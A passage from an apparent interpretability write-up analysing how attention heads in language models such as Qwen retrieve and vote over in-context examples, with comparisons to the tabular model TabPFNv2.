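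The limit applies only to what a head adds directly, and most of the reader heads' influence is indirect. Copying the outputs of twenty reader heads from a prompt with the opposite answer produced 60% of the full change. About a third of that effect reached the logits directly, and the rest passed through attention heads and MLPs in the last six layers. Those attention heads supply nearly all of the final margin, so a researcher looking only at direct contributions would find the heads that deliver the answer but miss most of the heads that retrieved it.

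The readers are also not interchangeable. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. But when Gao and Gao disabled the other seventeen, the margin fell by 0.89 nats, and even quadrupling the output of those three recovered only about half of the loss. The other readers apparently supply information that the three lack.

### One item or a vote

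The division of attention among slots is better evidence that the readout is a vote among items than the use of many heads, which could all read the same slot. When six slots match the query, a reader mixes the values of all six, so its output is an attention-weighted vote within the matching class.

The vote matters when the matching slots have different labels. Suppose a reader divides 0.18 of its attention equally among six matching slots, four labelled "foo" and two labelled "bar". It passes on 0.12 of the value for "foo" and 0.06 of the value for "bar". Relabelling one "foo" slot as "bar" makes both amounts 0.09. If nine matching slots shared the same 0.18, changing one label would shift the difference by 0.04 instead of 0.06, so each example counts for less as the number of matches grows.

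Individual readers are too imprecise for a single-item rule to work well. In a typical reader, a slot of the right class scores only 0.2 to 0.4 higher than one of the wrong class, while scores vary between slots by about 0.5 for other reasons. The highest-scoring slot will therefore sometimes have the wrong class. With equal numbers of examples in each class, a lead of 0.2 to 0.4 gives the right label 55–60% of the weight on the slots. Adding up many of these small majorities can still give a reliable answer.

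Accuracy rises from 60–80% with two examples per class to 96% with six, which also fits a vote, but the additional examples may strengthen the repeat signal as well as the vote. The jump from 20% with one example per class is even harder to interpret, because no label repeats in those prompts.

The same heads can also retrieve a single item. If only one slot matches the query and other labels repeat, the heads have only one relevant label to pass on. The prompt therefore partly determines whether the answer depends on one example or several, so a study that used only one kind of prompt could reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

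The influence of one example in a larger prompt is uncertain. In six-example prompts, replacing one sentence with one from the other class changed the margin by 2.87 nats in Qwen, 0.33 in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama. These effects differ by a factor of twelve, whereas Gao and Gao state that effects differ between models by up to a factor of three. Repeating the three-run relabelling test proposed for TabPFNv2 with different numbers of matching slots would measure one example's influence more directly.

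Attention is similarly flexible in counting tasks. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked language models to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately, its 32 most relevant heads spread their attention widely, and the effective number of records they attended to was 81% of the number present. This high figure is less surprising because the heads were selected partly for their breadth. But disabling them changed the count by an average of 55% of the true number, compared with 4% when random heads were disabled.

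In other measurements, when the same model reasoned step by step, attention heads attended to one record at a time as the model listed them. Attention can be sharp at every step even though the final count depends on all the records, as in Wu and Cao's chain-of-thought construction.

### Comparison with tabular models

The separation of keys from values probably carries over to tabular models, since it follows from how attention works. The warning about single heads probably does too. Removing any one reader in Qwen hardly affects the answer, and in TabPFNv2, removing the six heads at layer 9 one at a time causes far less total loss than flattening them all together. Both systems are also better described as a vote when several relevant examples are available.

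Labels can affect both where a model attends and what it retrieves. Swapping the labels in Qwen's prompts changed the margin by 0.56 nats through the keys of the eight sharpest readers, in the opposite direction to the main effect. Nguyen and colleagues found a related dependence on labels in tabular models, so the precaution of holding attention weights fixed in a relabelling test applies to both kinds of model.

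Gao and Gao's prompts and TabPFNv2 involve different notions of similarity. In the prompts, a slot either matches the query's class or does not, and one direction in the residual stream is enough to represent that. TabPFNv2's attention varies with the distance between rows, so some rows of a class receive more attention than others. The number of items also differs, and singling out one of up to 1,600 labelled rows takes a larger lead in attention score than singling out one of 12 sentences.

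Many of the components around the readers are specific to language. The brakes correct for the order of examples, which a tabular model doesn't need because the order of rows in a table has no meaning. The repeat signal helps distinguish a list of examples from ordinary text, which is also unnecessary for a tabular model because its input is always a labelled table.

Words also have meanings that the labels in a table lack. With natural labels such as "animal" and "food", Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats, but it fell to 0.35 when Gao and Gao swapped the two words throughout the prompt. The average of the two margins, about 2.9 nats, reflects the examples, and the remaining 2.5 or so of the original 5.40 reflects the words' meanings. Nearly half of the model's preference for the right label would therefore remain even if its attention retrieved nothing from the examples. For a test of retrieval,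 invented labels are closer to the class labels in a table.
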